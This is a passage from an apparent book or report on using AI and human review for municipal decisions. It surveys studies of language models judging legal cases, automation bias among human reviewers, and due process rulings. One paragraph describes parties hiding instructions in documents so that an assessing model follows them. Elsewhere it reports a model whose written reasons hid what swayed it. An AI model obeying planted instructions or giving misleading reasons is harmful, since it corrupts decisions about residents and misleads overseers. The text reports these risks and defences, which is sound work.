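For their second study, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) used a car accident case that Klerman and Spamann had already given to 61 US federal judges. They chose it because few judges ever hear a war crimes appeal. In the case, a passenger is severely injured while her friend is driving, and a court values her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, but Nebraska law doesn't. The judge must decide which state's law applies.

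The experimenters varied three things in two ways each, a 2×2×2 design with eight versions.

- The court. A court in Wyoming must apply the law of the state where the accident happened, which is a clear rule. A court in South Dakota must apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which is a looser standard. The experimenters took this to mean the state where both people lived.
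- The place. Either the accident happened in Kansas and both people lived in Nebraska, or the reverse.
- The sympathetic party. Either the passenger or the driver had the more appealing life story.

GPT-5 decided each version 25 times. It followed the law, as the experimenters defined it, in all 200 runs, while the judges did so in 52% of their decisions. Sympathy had no significant effect on either.

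| Court | Law that the court should apply | Judges who applied it | GPT-5 runs that applied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Nebraska (no cap) | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming | Kansas (cap) | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska (no cap) | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Kansas (cap) | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |
| All | | 32 of 61 | 200 of 200 |

Most of the judges got a South Dakota version, which lowered the overall figure to 52%. If all eight versions had equal weight, it would be 61%. The judges also had only 50 minutes and no clerks. Posner and Saran accept that running GPT-5 200 times is more like asking one person the same question many times than asking 200 judges, so the perfect score shows that GPT-5 reliably solves one legal problem.

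To check the result, the researchers told GPT-5 that it was taking part in an experiment, and it still scored 100%. It also couldn't identify the study that the materials came from. Gemini 3 Pro scored 100% too, while other models ranged from 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro down to 50% for GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout. GPT-4.1 got every South Dakota version right and every Wyoming version wrong, probably because it always chose the state where the two people lived.

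Klerman and Spamann recognised that their experiment can't separate the effect of using a rule instead of a standard from the effect of what each state's law says. The judges followed Wyoming's rule in 10 of 13 cases and South Dakota's standard in 22 of 48. This could mean that rules restrain judges better than standards do. But a judge who thinks that the place of the accident should matter most would also appear to follow the law more in Wyoming than in South Dakota, even if they don't care whether it is a rule or a standard. With only 13 judges in the Wyoming group, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

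### Mistakes or discretion?

The judges departed from the expected answer 29 times, and their written explanations give some support to the view that these were simply errors. In 14 of the 26 South Dakota departures, the judge wrote that the two people lived in different states. That was true only because the driver had moved after the accident, and the legal test is where they lived when it happened. GPT-5 didn't make this mistake.

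The other reading is that the judges were using discretion the law gives them. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer, since judges applying it must weigh several connections, including the place of the injury. If they are right, choosing the accident state's law was not in itself an error. That would leave three departures, all in Wyoming. In two, the judge openly relied on a public policy exception to avoid the Kansas cap.

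Many of the judges may have disliked the cap. Of the 61 judges, 42 chose Nebraska law, which gave the injured woman the full amount, although Nebraska was the expected answer in only 33 cases. In 2019, after the judges had taken part, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's cap as unconstitutional. A realist would say that law improves when judges notice that a rule treats people badly and some of them push against it, but a model that applies every rule perfectly also applies the bad ones.

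Each reading fits some of the judges, because mixing up the dates is a mistake and invoking public policy is a use of discretion. For a city, the important difference is whether the decision-maker states the reason for departing from the rule. If an official writes that a fine would be unfair because the road sign had fallen down, the city can accept that reason, reject it or change the rule. The leniency in the war crimes case is harder to defend, because none of the judges mentioned sympathy in their explanations.

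Posner doesn't conclude that models are better judges. In an April 2026 lecture, he pointed out that law students apply the law as rigidly as the models do and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?", according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Students may make poor judges because they have never questioned a difficult witness or seen what a ruling does to a family, but they may still be good at applying a clear precedent, and some city disputes require little more. Posner and Saran can imagine AI resolving low-stakes disputes governed by mechanical rules, subject to review by human judges.

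### Reasons that sound right

The reasons a model writes for its decision may not be what produced it, and the same is true of a judge's reasons. When GPT-4o assessed the war crimes conviction in the role of a legal scholar, the defendant's character affected its answers, but its explanations never mentioned this.

The reasons a model gives for a ruling can also look better than they are. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports how models from that year did on the qualifying exam for Poland's appeal body for public procurement. The best rulings could have seemed professionally drafted to a non-expert, but the examiners found misplaced reasoning and citations of provisions that don't exist. Across the models, factual correctness averaged 72% and the accuracy of the legal reasoning was below 40%. Current models may well do better, but a resident without a lawyer would still find it hard to tell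 a good ruling from a bad one that is well written.

The experiments suggest that changing a fact that shouldn't matter, and seeing whether the result changes, is a better check than reading the explanation. For example, a city could rerun Ilse's complaint under a different surname. This is much easier with software than with an official, who would remember the first version. Such tests have revealed bias. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* describes a study in which GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as jurors in sexual assault cases. The models were more consistent than human jurors, but they judged White defendants more harshly than other defendants, a bias also found in people.

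### The same question twenty times

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) reports an element of chance in how language models decide hard cases. As a parallel, it cites a Virginia judge who settled a custody dispute by tossing a coin and was later removed from office by the state's supreme court.

Researchers took 500 US appeal cases in which the judges had disagreed, changed the names and had a model summarise each case in five paragraphs. They then asked three models which side should win each case, repeating the question 20 times in the same words and with the settings that should make answers most repeatable. They counted a model as unstable on a case if even one of its 20 answers named a different winner. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory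 answers found no unsound analysis in them, only arguments weighed differently.

All of these models date from 2024. The test was also strict, because the questions had divided real judges and one differing answer in 20 was enough to fail. Newer models still vary slightly on questions like these. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) repeatedly gave models the facts and legal issue from 15 split appeals, without the parties' arguments. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave their most common answer 89% to 97% of the time.

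Harder questions make some language models less consistent, but not all. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested how often models that grade pairs of answers change their verdict when the two answers swap places, which is a different task from deciding legal cases. Seven of 16 models changed their verdict at least 1.5 times as often on a harder set of questions as on an easier one. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed theirs less often on the harder set.

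Some variation on close questions may be unavoidable, because human judges disagree about them too. Posner said in his lecture that when a case could go either way, he would rather have a person than a model toss the coin, because people can then argue about the result.

### Who speaks last

The order of the evidence shouldn't affect a decision either. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) used six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one passage that suggested guilt and one that suggested innocence. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people, including judges and prosecutors, who had read the same cases in an earlier study. In some trials, the participant also gave a provisional rating after the first passage.

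| | Guilt evidence first | Guilt evidence last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, one rating | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o, one rating | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-5.2, one rating | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| People, after a provisional rating | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o, after a provisional rating | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2, after a provisional rating | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

Information presented last carried more weight. This effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2, the newer model, than in people, so GPT-5.2 was fairer on this measure. But the effect more than doubled when GPT-5.2 had to give a provisional rating, which matters to a city that wants to screen complaints before deciding them.

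Changing the instructions didn't solve the problem. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced the effect a little, but telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased it. The models could answer only with a number. A system that first wrote out its analysis might behave differently, so a city should test a system in the form it plans to use.

### Better lawyers and hidden instructions

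Parties want to win, so a city also has to know how far they can influence a model. A good judge is open to persuasion, since otherwise hearing the parties would be pointless, but shouldn't simply side with the better writer.

Suttle and Lillis measured this by having four models write arguments for both sides of their 15 appeals. Twenty judge set-ups, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, then decided between pairs of arguments by different writers. Random assignment put each writer on either side of each case, so if only the merits mattered, every writer would win about half the time. The measure for each pair of writers is

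persuadability = |wins by A − wins by B| / (2 × number of contests).

It is 0 if the two writers win equally often and 0.5 if one of them always wins. If A wins 75 contests out of 100, it is 50/200, or 0.25.

Every set-up favoured some writers over others. When the larger models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were the judges, the stronger writer in the most lopsided pairing took between 66% and 79% of the wins. Some of that advantage is proper, because a better argument should sometimes win. But two law graduates who compared the arguments agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100 of 180 pairs. The models consistently ranked GPT-4o's arguments last and neither graduate did, so the models were responding partly to something the graduates didn't value.

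Changing which side came first reversed the result in 11% of contests for Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 14–18% for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in 58% for a small OpenAI model on its lowest reasoning setting. The small model had looked the least persuadable, but better arguments seem not to have swayed it because it couldn't distinguish them from worse ones.

An argument can sway a language model more when it comes as a reply to the model's decision. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 received an argument against a conclusion it had reached, without being reminded of that conclusion, it changed its answer in 11% or 18% of trials, depending on its reasoning setting. When the same argument came as a reply to its decision, it changed its answer in 55% or 66%. GPT-5.1 did not show this effect. A city that shows people a provisional AI ruling and invites comments should therefore let the other side comment too,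 and have the model decide again from both sets of arguments instead of continuing one party's conversation.

A party can also try to influence the model by putting instructions in its documents, perhaps where a human reader wouldn't notice them. The model may follow them because it receives both its own instructions and the parties' documents as text. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) discusses this risk for grant applications, where the applicant also writes the document that the model assesses. It proposes converting every submission to a standard form before the model reads it and checking for attempted instructions. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, and researchers are still working on defences. A city could at least show the other party and the reviewing official the exact text the model received.

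### Back to the bar

To decide Ilse's case, someone first has to work out which version of the bylaw applied that night, what Marek's permit allowed and whether a festival had extended his hours. These questions are much like the one about Kansas and Nebraska. The documents contain the answers, and GPT-5's results suggest that a current model would be good at finding them.

The main dispute, however, is about what happened. In both of Posner and Saran's experiments, the facts were already settled, so nobody had to decide whether a witness, such as a barman testifying for his employer, was lying. The war crimes judges had an agreed statement, and the accident judges had the findings of a colleague who had stepped down. The Polish criminal cases did contain conflicting evidence, but Bessis and colleagues measured whether the order changed the rating, not whether the rating was correct. So a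 model could pass all of these tests and still be bad at deciding whom to believe.

A language model would also have only the statements people sent in. An inspector can ask the barman when he locked up, or stand in Ilse's bedroom while Marek plays the same music at the same volume. A model could suggest these steps, but somebody has to carry them out, and better reasoning about four short statements can't replace them.

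If the music was still on at one, somebody must decide whether it was unreasonable, which raises the same problem as South Dakota's standard. A model might treat every bar the same way, but it would also be setting the city's policy on how much noise people must put up with. The council can set a numerical limit or leave the judgment to an official, as it can with clearing a market pitch "within a reasonable time". Choosing between a warning, a fine and shorter hours raises the same issue, and none of the experiments asked a model to choose a penalty.

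Marek may have a lawyer, while Ilse typed her complaint on her phone at two in the morning. Suttle and Lillis's results suggest that this difference could affect a model's ruling, as it could a person's. The city could have the model decide the case several times, alternating the order of the two accounts, and pass it to an official whenever the answers differ. Agreement would show only that the answer is stable, as GPT-4.1's was in Wyoming, not that it is correct.

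The model would be more useful if it listed the points on which the witnesses disagree and the evidence that could settle each one. For instance, the bar's sound system may keep a log. If the log shows that the music stopped at 11.02, the inspector should probably visit the flat across the courtyard.

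## Whether human review catches the machine's mistakes

An inspector who visits a flat can gather his own evidence, but most officials who check software's work have only a score, a photograph or a draft to go on, and a long queue of similar cases. Cities rely heavily on these officials because "a person reviews every case" is an easy answer when a councillor asks what happens if the system is wrong.

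### Review, sign-off, monitoring and audit

An official provides meaningful human involvement if she looks at the photograph of Dorina's stall before the fine goes out, notices that nobody is buying anything, and has the time, information and authority to close the case. If she clicks "approve" because the system flagged a violation, she is only signing off. A technician who watches the daily number of fines is monitoring the system, and may notice that fines doubled on Friday, but he doesn't look at individual photographs such as Dorina's. Someone who samples last month's fines is auditing the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for organising oversight, assigns case-by-case and system-wide oversight to different people with different training.

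The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has spelled out what a reviewer must be able to do. The draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making) says that the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect it
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter it
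- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

A person has to be involved in every decision before it takes effect. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because they leave the unchecked decisions with no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement. The organisation should also record how the person took part. Reviewing a decision afterwards, at the request of the person affected, is a separate safeguard, which the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls human intervention.

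The guidance was still a draft in mid-November 2026. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). Its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, lists its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A separate statutory code will carry more weight because courts will have to take it into account, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026). The regulator was collecting evidence for that code until 20 November (Rijo, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, 2026).

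The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* found that most of the employers it looked at believed their recruitment software only supported decisions, but the evidence suggested that the software was often making them. In one case study, the software rated candidates red, amber or green, and the manager had been trained to review all of them. The manager read the green applications but only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as automated even though a person clicked the button, so the candidates who most needed a human decision didn't get one.

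### Errors that survive review

"A human reviews it, so it is safe" depends on four assumptions about the reviewer.

1. She can tell a wrong output from a right one.
2. She has the time and information to do it.
3. She may overrule the system, and doing so won't count against her.
4. She doesn't share the system's blind spots.

Each can be partly true, so it helps to put numbers on the result. Suppose the system errs in a share e of cases and reviewers catch a share d of those errors. Then e × (1 − d) remains. Reviewers also make mistakes of their own, so let w be the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change. The share of wrong decisions after review is

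e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × w.

If reviewers catch 60% of errors and spoil 2% of correct outputs, the results are as follows.

| Errors before review | Errors that reviewers miss | Errors that reviewers add | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.0% | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

The reviewers are equally good in every row, but in the last one they more than double the number of errors. With these figures, review reduces errors only if the software is wrong in more than about 3% of cases. A city can limit the damage by letting reviewers cancel fines but not add them. Any errors they introduce will then be unpunished violations.

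The formula also assumes that every output reaches a reviewer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of how to test AI for public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs people review. In the earlier example of a million checks, the software raised 10,980 flags, of which 9,990 were false, and missed 10 violations. If reviewers dismiss nine out of ten false flags and one in twenty correct ones, the city will issue 999 undeserved fines and about 940 deserved ones. More than half of its fines will be wrong, even after a fairly good review. Reviewers won't see the 10 missed violations, because the software didn't flag them.

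### Three minutes a case

At three minutes each, reviewing 10,980 flags takes 549 hours, about a third of a full-time official's year, which most cities could afford. In three minutes, an official can look at a photograph and check a permit, but doesn't have time to phone the trader or find out whether a festival had extended her hours. At 20 minutes each, the same flags take 3,660 hours, more than two full-time jobs.

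New York says people review about 40,000 camera violations every day. At three minutes each, that would take 250 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. An inspector who approves 400 fines in eight hours has 72 seconds for each. A city can make this calculation before it buys a system, and if the budget allows less time than a careful check takes, the city shouldn't call the result human review.

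More time won't help a reviewer who lacks the right information. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers on eligibility for benefits. The public algorithm register stresses that the caseworker has the final say. But if a database fault produces a wrong recommendation, the caseworker has to recognise it, or someone may lose a benefit they are entitled to. She would need the applicant's own documents to notice the error, because the recommendation may look like any other.

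### When people follow bad advice

Researchers have tested the first assumption by giving people wrong advice to see whether they follow it. The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias, and experts have it too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images with help from an AI system's estimate. The relevant question was whether the share was above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts abandoned their initial answer for the AI's. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and gave up a correct answer in 38. Time pressure didn't make them give up correct answers more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

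Those 38 cases are about 7% of all the assessments. The figure would be different with an AI system that was wrong more or less often, so a city can't use it to predict how its own staff would perform. The cases do show that forming an opinion first doesn't fully protect people from bad advice.

A newer experiment more closely resembles software passing its doubtful cases to a person. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, of which it got 46 right and 76 wrong. Seeing the model's two best answers made people much more accurate on the questions it had got right, but hardly helped on the others, where people adopted a wrong AI answer more often than not. This pattern disappeared when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers, but their accuracy barely improved. If a city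 refers a case to an official because the software is unsure, showing her the software's best guess may lead her to repeat its mistake.

Human reviewers don't reliably notice when an algorithm discriminates. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice (EU Policy Lab, 2025). The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. The fair system reduced gender bias but didn't eliminate it, according to the EU Policy Lab. Improving the software therefore helped, but human review did not make up for a biased system.

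### Advice that fits a hunch

People don't accept everything a computer tells them, and what they accept can depend on what they already believe. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in the Netherlands by giving people a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Those given the algorithm's prediction were no more likely to follow it, so the experiment found no automation bias. A second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

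The two researchers then repeated the test with Dutch civil servants and found neither effect. They suggested that the recent childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the improvement may fade as people forget the scandal.

Dutch police officers using a mock crime-prediction system followed its advice when it matched their professional intuition, according to *'Just like I thought'*. Explaining the advice had no effect on their trust in it. Such an officer may well correct the software when its advice contradicts good judgment. But developers often train software on officials' past decisions, so the software and the official may share a prejudice, and then neither the software nor the official's review will correct it. This is a problem for the fourth assumption, and giving the official more time won't solve it.

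### Green's criticism

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents that rely on human oversight. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by software, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three approaches have two flaws.

People are mostly unable to do what policies requiring human review ask of them. US judges, for example, often override risk scores, but frequently to detain people whose scores favour release. Explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. Green thinks the task itself is part of the problem. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to recognise its bad predictions, which is harder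 than making their own predictions.

The second flaw is that a promise of human review makes a bad system easier to adopt and gives its owners someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a plainly incorrect face match, the companies behind the technology and the police chief all blamed the investigators, even though the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

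Green wants an agency to prove, before using a particular algorithm, that its staff can oversee the algorithm and make better decisions with it than without it. The agency would test this in experiments, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, and would need approval from the public or an elected body. He accepts mostly or entirely automated decisions when they need little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy. He would not use an untrustworthy algorithm for decisions that need a lot of discretion.

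### What review can still do

Some of the evidence that reviewers miss a machine's mistakes comes from people who had little reason to try. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who were paid by the task and judged things they knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise says that automation bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Green himself cites an evaluation from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

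Reviewers have also done well in some of the city systems already described. Reviewers in Queensland rejected most of the flags from roadside cameras, and those in Baltimore County quickly cancelled the false gun alert. Both groups could check a picture for a phone or a gun. An official who reviews a welfare applicant's risk score of 0.7 has nothing comparable to look at. Green's criticism is therefore more convincing for predictions than for findings that a reviewer can check directly.

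Human review may be useful for more than catching errors. *Better together*, a defence of human oversight under the EU's AI Act, connects oversight with fairness, meaning accountability and empathy as well as non-discrimination. A person can listen to Dorina and take responsibility for the answer. That only works if the person really makes the decision, which is a reason to review fewer cases and spend longer on each.

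### Designing a better review

A simple change is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the software's. Green cites experiments in which this improved decisions, though the medical experts still followed some bad advice when they decided first. The order may not be decisive. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second. Neither arrangement clearly beat the AI alone. Deciding first also takes longer, but it gives the city a record of what its officials would have done without the software, which it can't get any other way once everyone sees the output.

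The city can measure d directly by slipping files with known errors into the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch, much as airports insert images of weapons into baggage X-rays. If reviewers catch 35 of 50, the estimate is 70%, though with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be from about 56% to 81%. Some of the test files should be correct, so that the city can measure w as well. The errors must also resemble real ones. A photograph of an empty street only tests whether the reviewer is paying attention. To test whether she knows what counts as trading, the city could use a photograph of a trader packing up. Someone has to remove the test files before they lead to fines.

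As with risk scores, random checks are needed to find errors that never reach a reviewer, but they work better for common errors than for rare ones. If officials recheck 1,000 of the 989,020 unflagged cases in the earlier example and find nothing, the rest could still include nearly 3,000 missed violations. Drawing more of the sample from cases just below the threshold would find more violations for the same effort, but the city would still need some purely random checks to find those to which the software gave low scores.

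Override rates are easy to collect, but they don't show what share of errors reviewers catch. In 2019 the ICO wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with the system and couldn't show that they had assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). But reviewers will override 2% of outputs if the software is wrong 2% of the time and they catch every error, and also if it is wrong 20% of the time and they catch one error in ten. Only cases seeded with known errors, or decisions made independently of the software, can show which is happening. A minimum quota of overrides could do harm, since reviewers could meet it by changing correct decisions.

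Whether reviewers override the system also depends on how much effort or risk that involves. The ICO said in 2019 that reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for each override, while agreement takes one click. Requiring a one-sentence reason for either decision would reduce that difference and show whether the reviewer had opened the file.

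### The Quebec judges' pilot

Another option is to limit what the software produces, so that there is less to review and errors are easier to find. The Quebec Superior Court finished a pilot of this kind a few weeks before it annulled the arbitrator's award with the invented cases. According to the court's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026), 22 volunteer judges used nine AI assistants from December 2025 to March 2026 for tasks such as revising text, translating and finding provisions in the civil and criminal codes. The court did not allow the tools to draft judgments or interpret the law. The tools had no automatic access to case files, so judges pasted in each excerpt themselves. More than half of the 893 sessions were with the writing assistant.

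A judge can check a translated paragraph against the original, or look up an article that a search tool has found, faster than they could redo the legal analysis behind a draft ruling. The court tested the tools with 90 questions and found that the citation assistant had produced a fabrication, but the test doesn't show whether a busy judge would have noticed it. None of the judges reported that AI had influenced a decision. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because people often don't realise that advice has changed how they decide.

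Halfway through the pilot, an update to the Microsoft platform changed how the assistants behaved, and the team had to retest everything before continuing. A city in that position would also need to retest its reviewers, because they may have learned to spot the old version's mistakes and could miss different ones in the new version.

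## Notice, reasons and appeal

Dorina had stopped serving at nine, but a reviewer can't tell that from the photograph of her stall. Even a careful official with the power to cancel the fine may never find out unless somebody asks her. Due process is the set of legal protections that require an authority to ask. It governs what the authority owes a person before or after acting against them.

The four basic protections are notice, reasons, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. Notice means that the city tells Dorina what it has done, or plans to do, in time for her to respond. A message in an app is poor notice if the same app has locked her out. Reasons tell her which rule the city thinks she broke and on what evidence. A hearing is a chance to give her side to someone who will take it into account, which for a small fine may be a written statement or a phone call. Sending the photograph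 back to the model that misread it doesn't give her that chance. The person who decides must also be impartial, so a supplier that earns a fee for every fine shouldn't hear objections to them.

In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), a ruling about teachers in Houston, the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas said that due process should reduce mistakes and let people feel that the government has dealt with them fairly. More accurate software helps only with the first of these purposes.

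### Eldridge's disability benefits

How much procedure a person should get, and how early, depends on what they could lose. American courts use a test from the US Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge*, decided in 1976. Officials had concluded from a questionnaire and medical reports that George Eldridge was no longer disabled. They gave him their reasons and a chance to reply in writing, then stopped his benefits. He argued that they should have held a hearing first. The court weighed three factors:

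1. the private interest that the action affects
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and the probable value of extra safeguards
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

The Supreme Court ruled against Eldridge because his benefits didn't depend on financial need, the question was mainly a medical one that written reports could answer, and anyone who won a later hearing got full back pay. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the court had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare, because the recipients might have nothing else to live on. Back pay would have come too late for Eldridge's family, who, as Justice Brennan pointed out in his dissent, had already lost their home and furniture and were sleeping in one bed.

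A city can put numbers on the three factors, although courts usually don't. Suppose a parking fine is 60 euros and 5% of fines are wrong. A hearing before every fine would prevent at most 3 euros of wrongful fines per case (5% of 60), but might cost 40 euros in staff time. The city can therefore fine first and hear objections later, as long as it refunds people who win. If enclosing the photograph with each fine costs 20 cents, doing so is worthwhile even if it leads to the correction of only one fine in 300.

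The result is different for a benefit. Suppose software flags recipients as ineligible and 40% of its flags are correct, about the same share as with HMRC's travel data. As in the earlier benefit example, a wrongful suspension costs a family 600 euros. Before suspending payments, the city could write to recipients and give them a month to reply. If two-thirds of the eligible families reply in time, the letter prevents an average of 240 euros of harm per flag (60% × 2/3 × 600). The letter costs 10 euros to send and process, and the city pays each ineligible recipient another 200 euros during that month, so the average cost per flag is 90 euros (10 + 40% × 200). On these figures, writing first is better unless more than 65% of the flags are correct.

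### Rules that nobody debated

The Eldridge test concerns decisions that officials make one case at a time. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) argues that automation undermines this kind of protection. In American law, an agency normally has to publish a draft and take comments before it makes a general rule, and has to give a person notice and a chance to be heard when it applies a rule to them. Automated systems make and apply rules at once. A programmer who decides that "a reasonable time" means 30 minutes has made a rule without public comment, and the program then applies it to people without hearing them.

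Colorado's benefits system was one of Citron's main examples. Its programmers had encoded more than 900 rules incorrectly, so the system applied policies that no legislature or agency had adopted.

An individual hearing is a weak remedy for this kind of fault. If hiring someone to examine the camera software would cost Dorina 5,000 euros, she won't do it to contest a 150-euro fine, even though the same fault may have produced 400 wrong fines worth 60,000 euros. Citron proposes replacing part of the contest between citizen and agency with what she calls an inquisitorial model of quality control, in which somebody would have a duty to look for faults in the system whether or not a resident had complained. She also wants agencies to open the rules in the code to inspection, test them, and keep records showing which rule produced each decision.

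Citron's proposal supplements the hearing but can't replace it. An auditor testing the camera software may find that it often mistakes packing up for trading, but only Dorina and her brother can say what they were doing that Friday.

### Secret scores in Houston

Houston's school district rated its teachers with EVAAS, software owned by the company SAS. The software compared the progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the state average, then divided the difference by a measure of statistical uncertainty. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories, so teachers with almost identical scores, such as −1.99 and −2.01, could fall into different categories. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of its "ineffective" teachers, and in the school years from 2011 to 2014 it removed between 20% and 25% of them a year.

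The teachers' union and several teachers sued. Where they sued, a teacher who faces dismissal must be told the reason in enough detail to show any error in it. The district gave teachers a general description of the scoring method and a list of the pupils linked to them, but SAS kept the code secret even from the district. The district didn't check the scores, and admitted that no teacher could reproduce their own. The union's expert couldn't reproduce the scores either, though he had much better access to the code than a teacher would.

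Correcting a score was nearly as difficult. The district told teachers that it couldn't recalculate one score without paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change every other teacher's score. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas thought this made matters worse for the teachers, because if one wrong score can alter all the others, a teacher can't verify their own without everyone's data.

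The court relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers, whose employer had dismissed them after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The controllers could read about the laboratory's methods and question its director, but an appeal court ruled that this was not enough because the samples no longer existed and couldn't be tested again. A teacher with a general description of EVAAS was in much the same position.

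The district argued that due process didn't entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. The court agreed, but held that protecting those secrets didn't justify violating employees' rights. If a public body's policy relies on a secret algorithm that is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to strike down the policy without disclosing the trade secrets. A city can avoid this problem by refusing any software contract that prevents an outside expert from rerunning a resident's case.

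This ruling let the claim go to trial but didn't decide the case. The parties settled in October 2017 (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*). According to the teachers' union AFT, the district promised not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't independently test or challenge.

The teachers also argued that EVAAS was too biased and unstable to measure good teaching, but they lost on this point. The court said the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" as long as they have some rational connection to the goal. Due process can therefore give someone the right to check that a score was calculated correctly under the system's own method, without giving them a right to a good method.

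### Two refusal letters

The material that Houston gave its teachers described a model. A person who wants to contest a decision needs reasons they can answer. Suppose Dorina applies for a rent supplement and the city refuses. One letter could explain the model:

> We assessed your application with a model that uses 23 factors and was trained on 41,000 earlier applications. In your case, household income had the most influence, followed by household size and time at your address. Your score was 0.41, and an application needs at least 0.50.

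Another could give reasons:

> We refused your application because your household earned 2,640 euros in September and the limit for two adults is 2,100. We counted 1,490 euros that you earned and 1,150 that your brother earned, because the register lists him at your address. If he was not living with you in September, the limit for one adult applies, which is 1,600 euros. You can send us his new lease or a similar document by 14 November, and we will decide again.

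Everything in the first letter may be true, but Dorina has no way to dispute a score of 0.41. The second letter gives her facts she can check, and she sees at once that it counts the income of her brother, who moved out in the spring. Her own income is under the limit.

The city could send Dorina a third kind of letter, saying that she would have qualified if her household had earned 540 euros less. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation, meaning one that shows what would have changed the result. It can help someone who plans to apply again, but it doesn't show Dorina that the city counted the wrong person's wages.

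The model explanation is still useful to other readers. An auditor checking whether the model treats tenants from some districts unfairly needs the list of factors and their weights far more than Dorina's wage figures.

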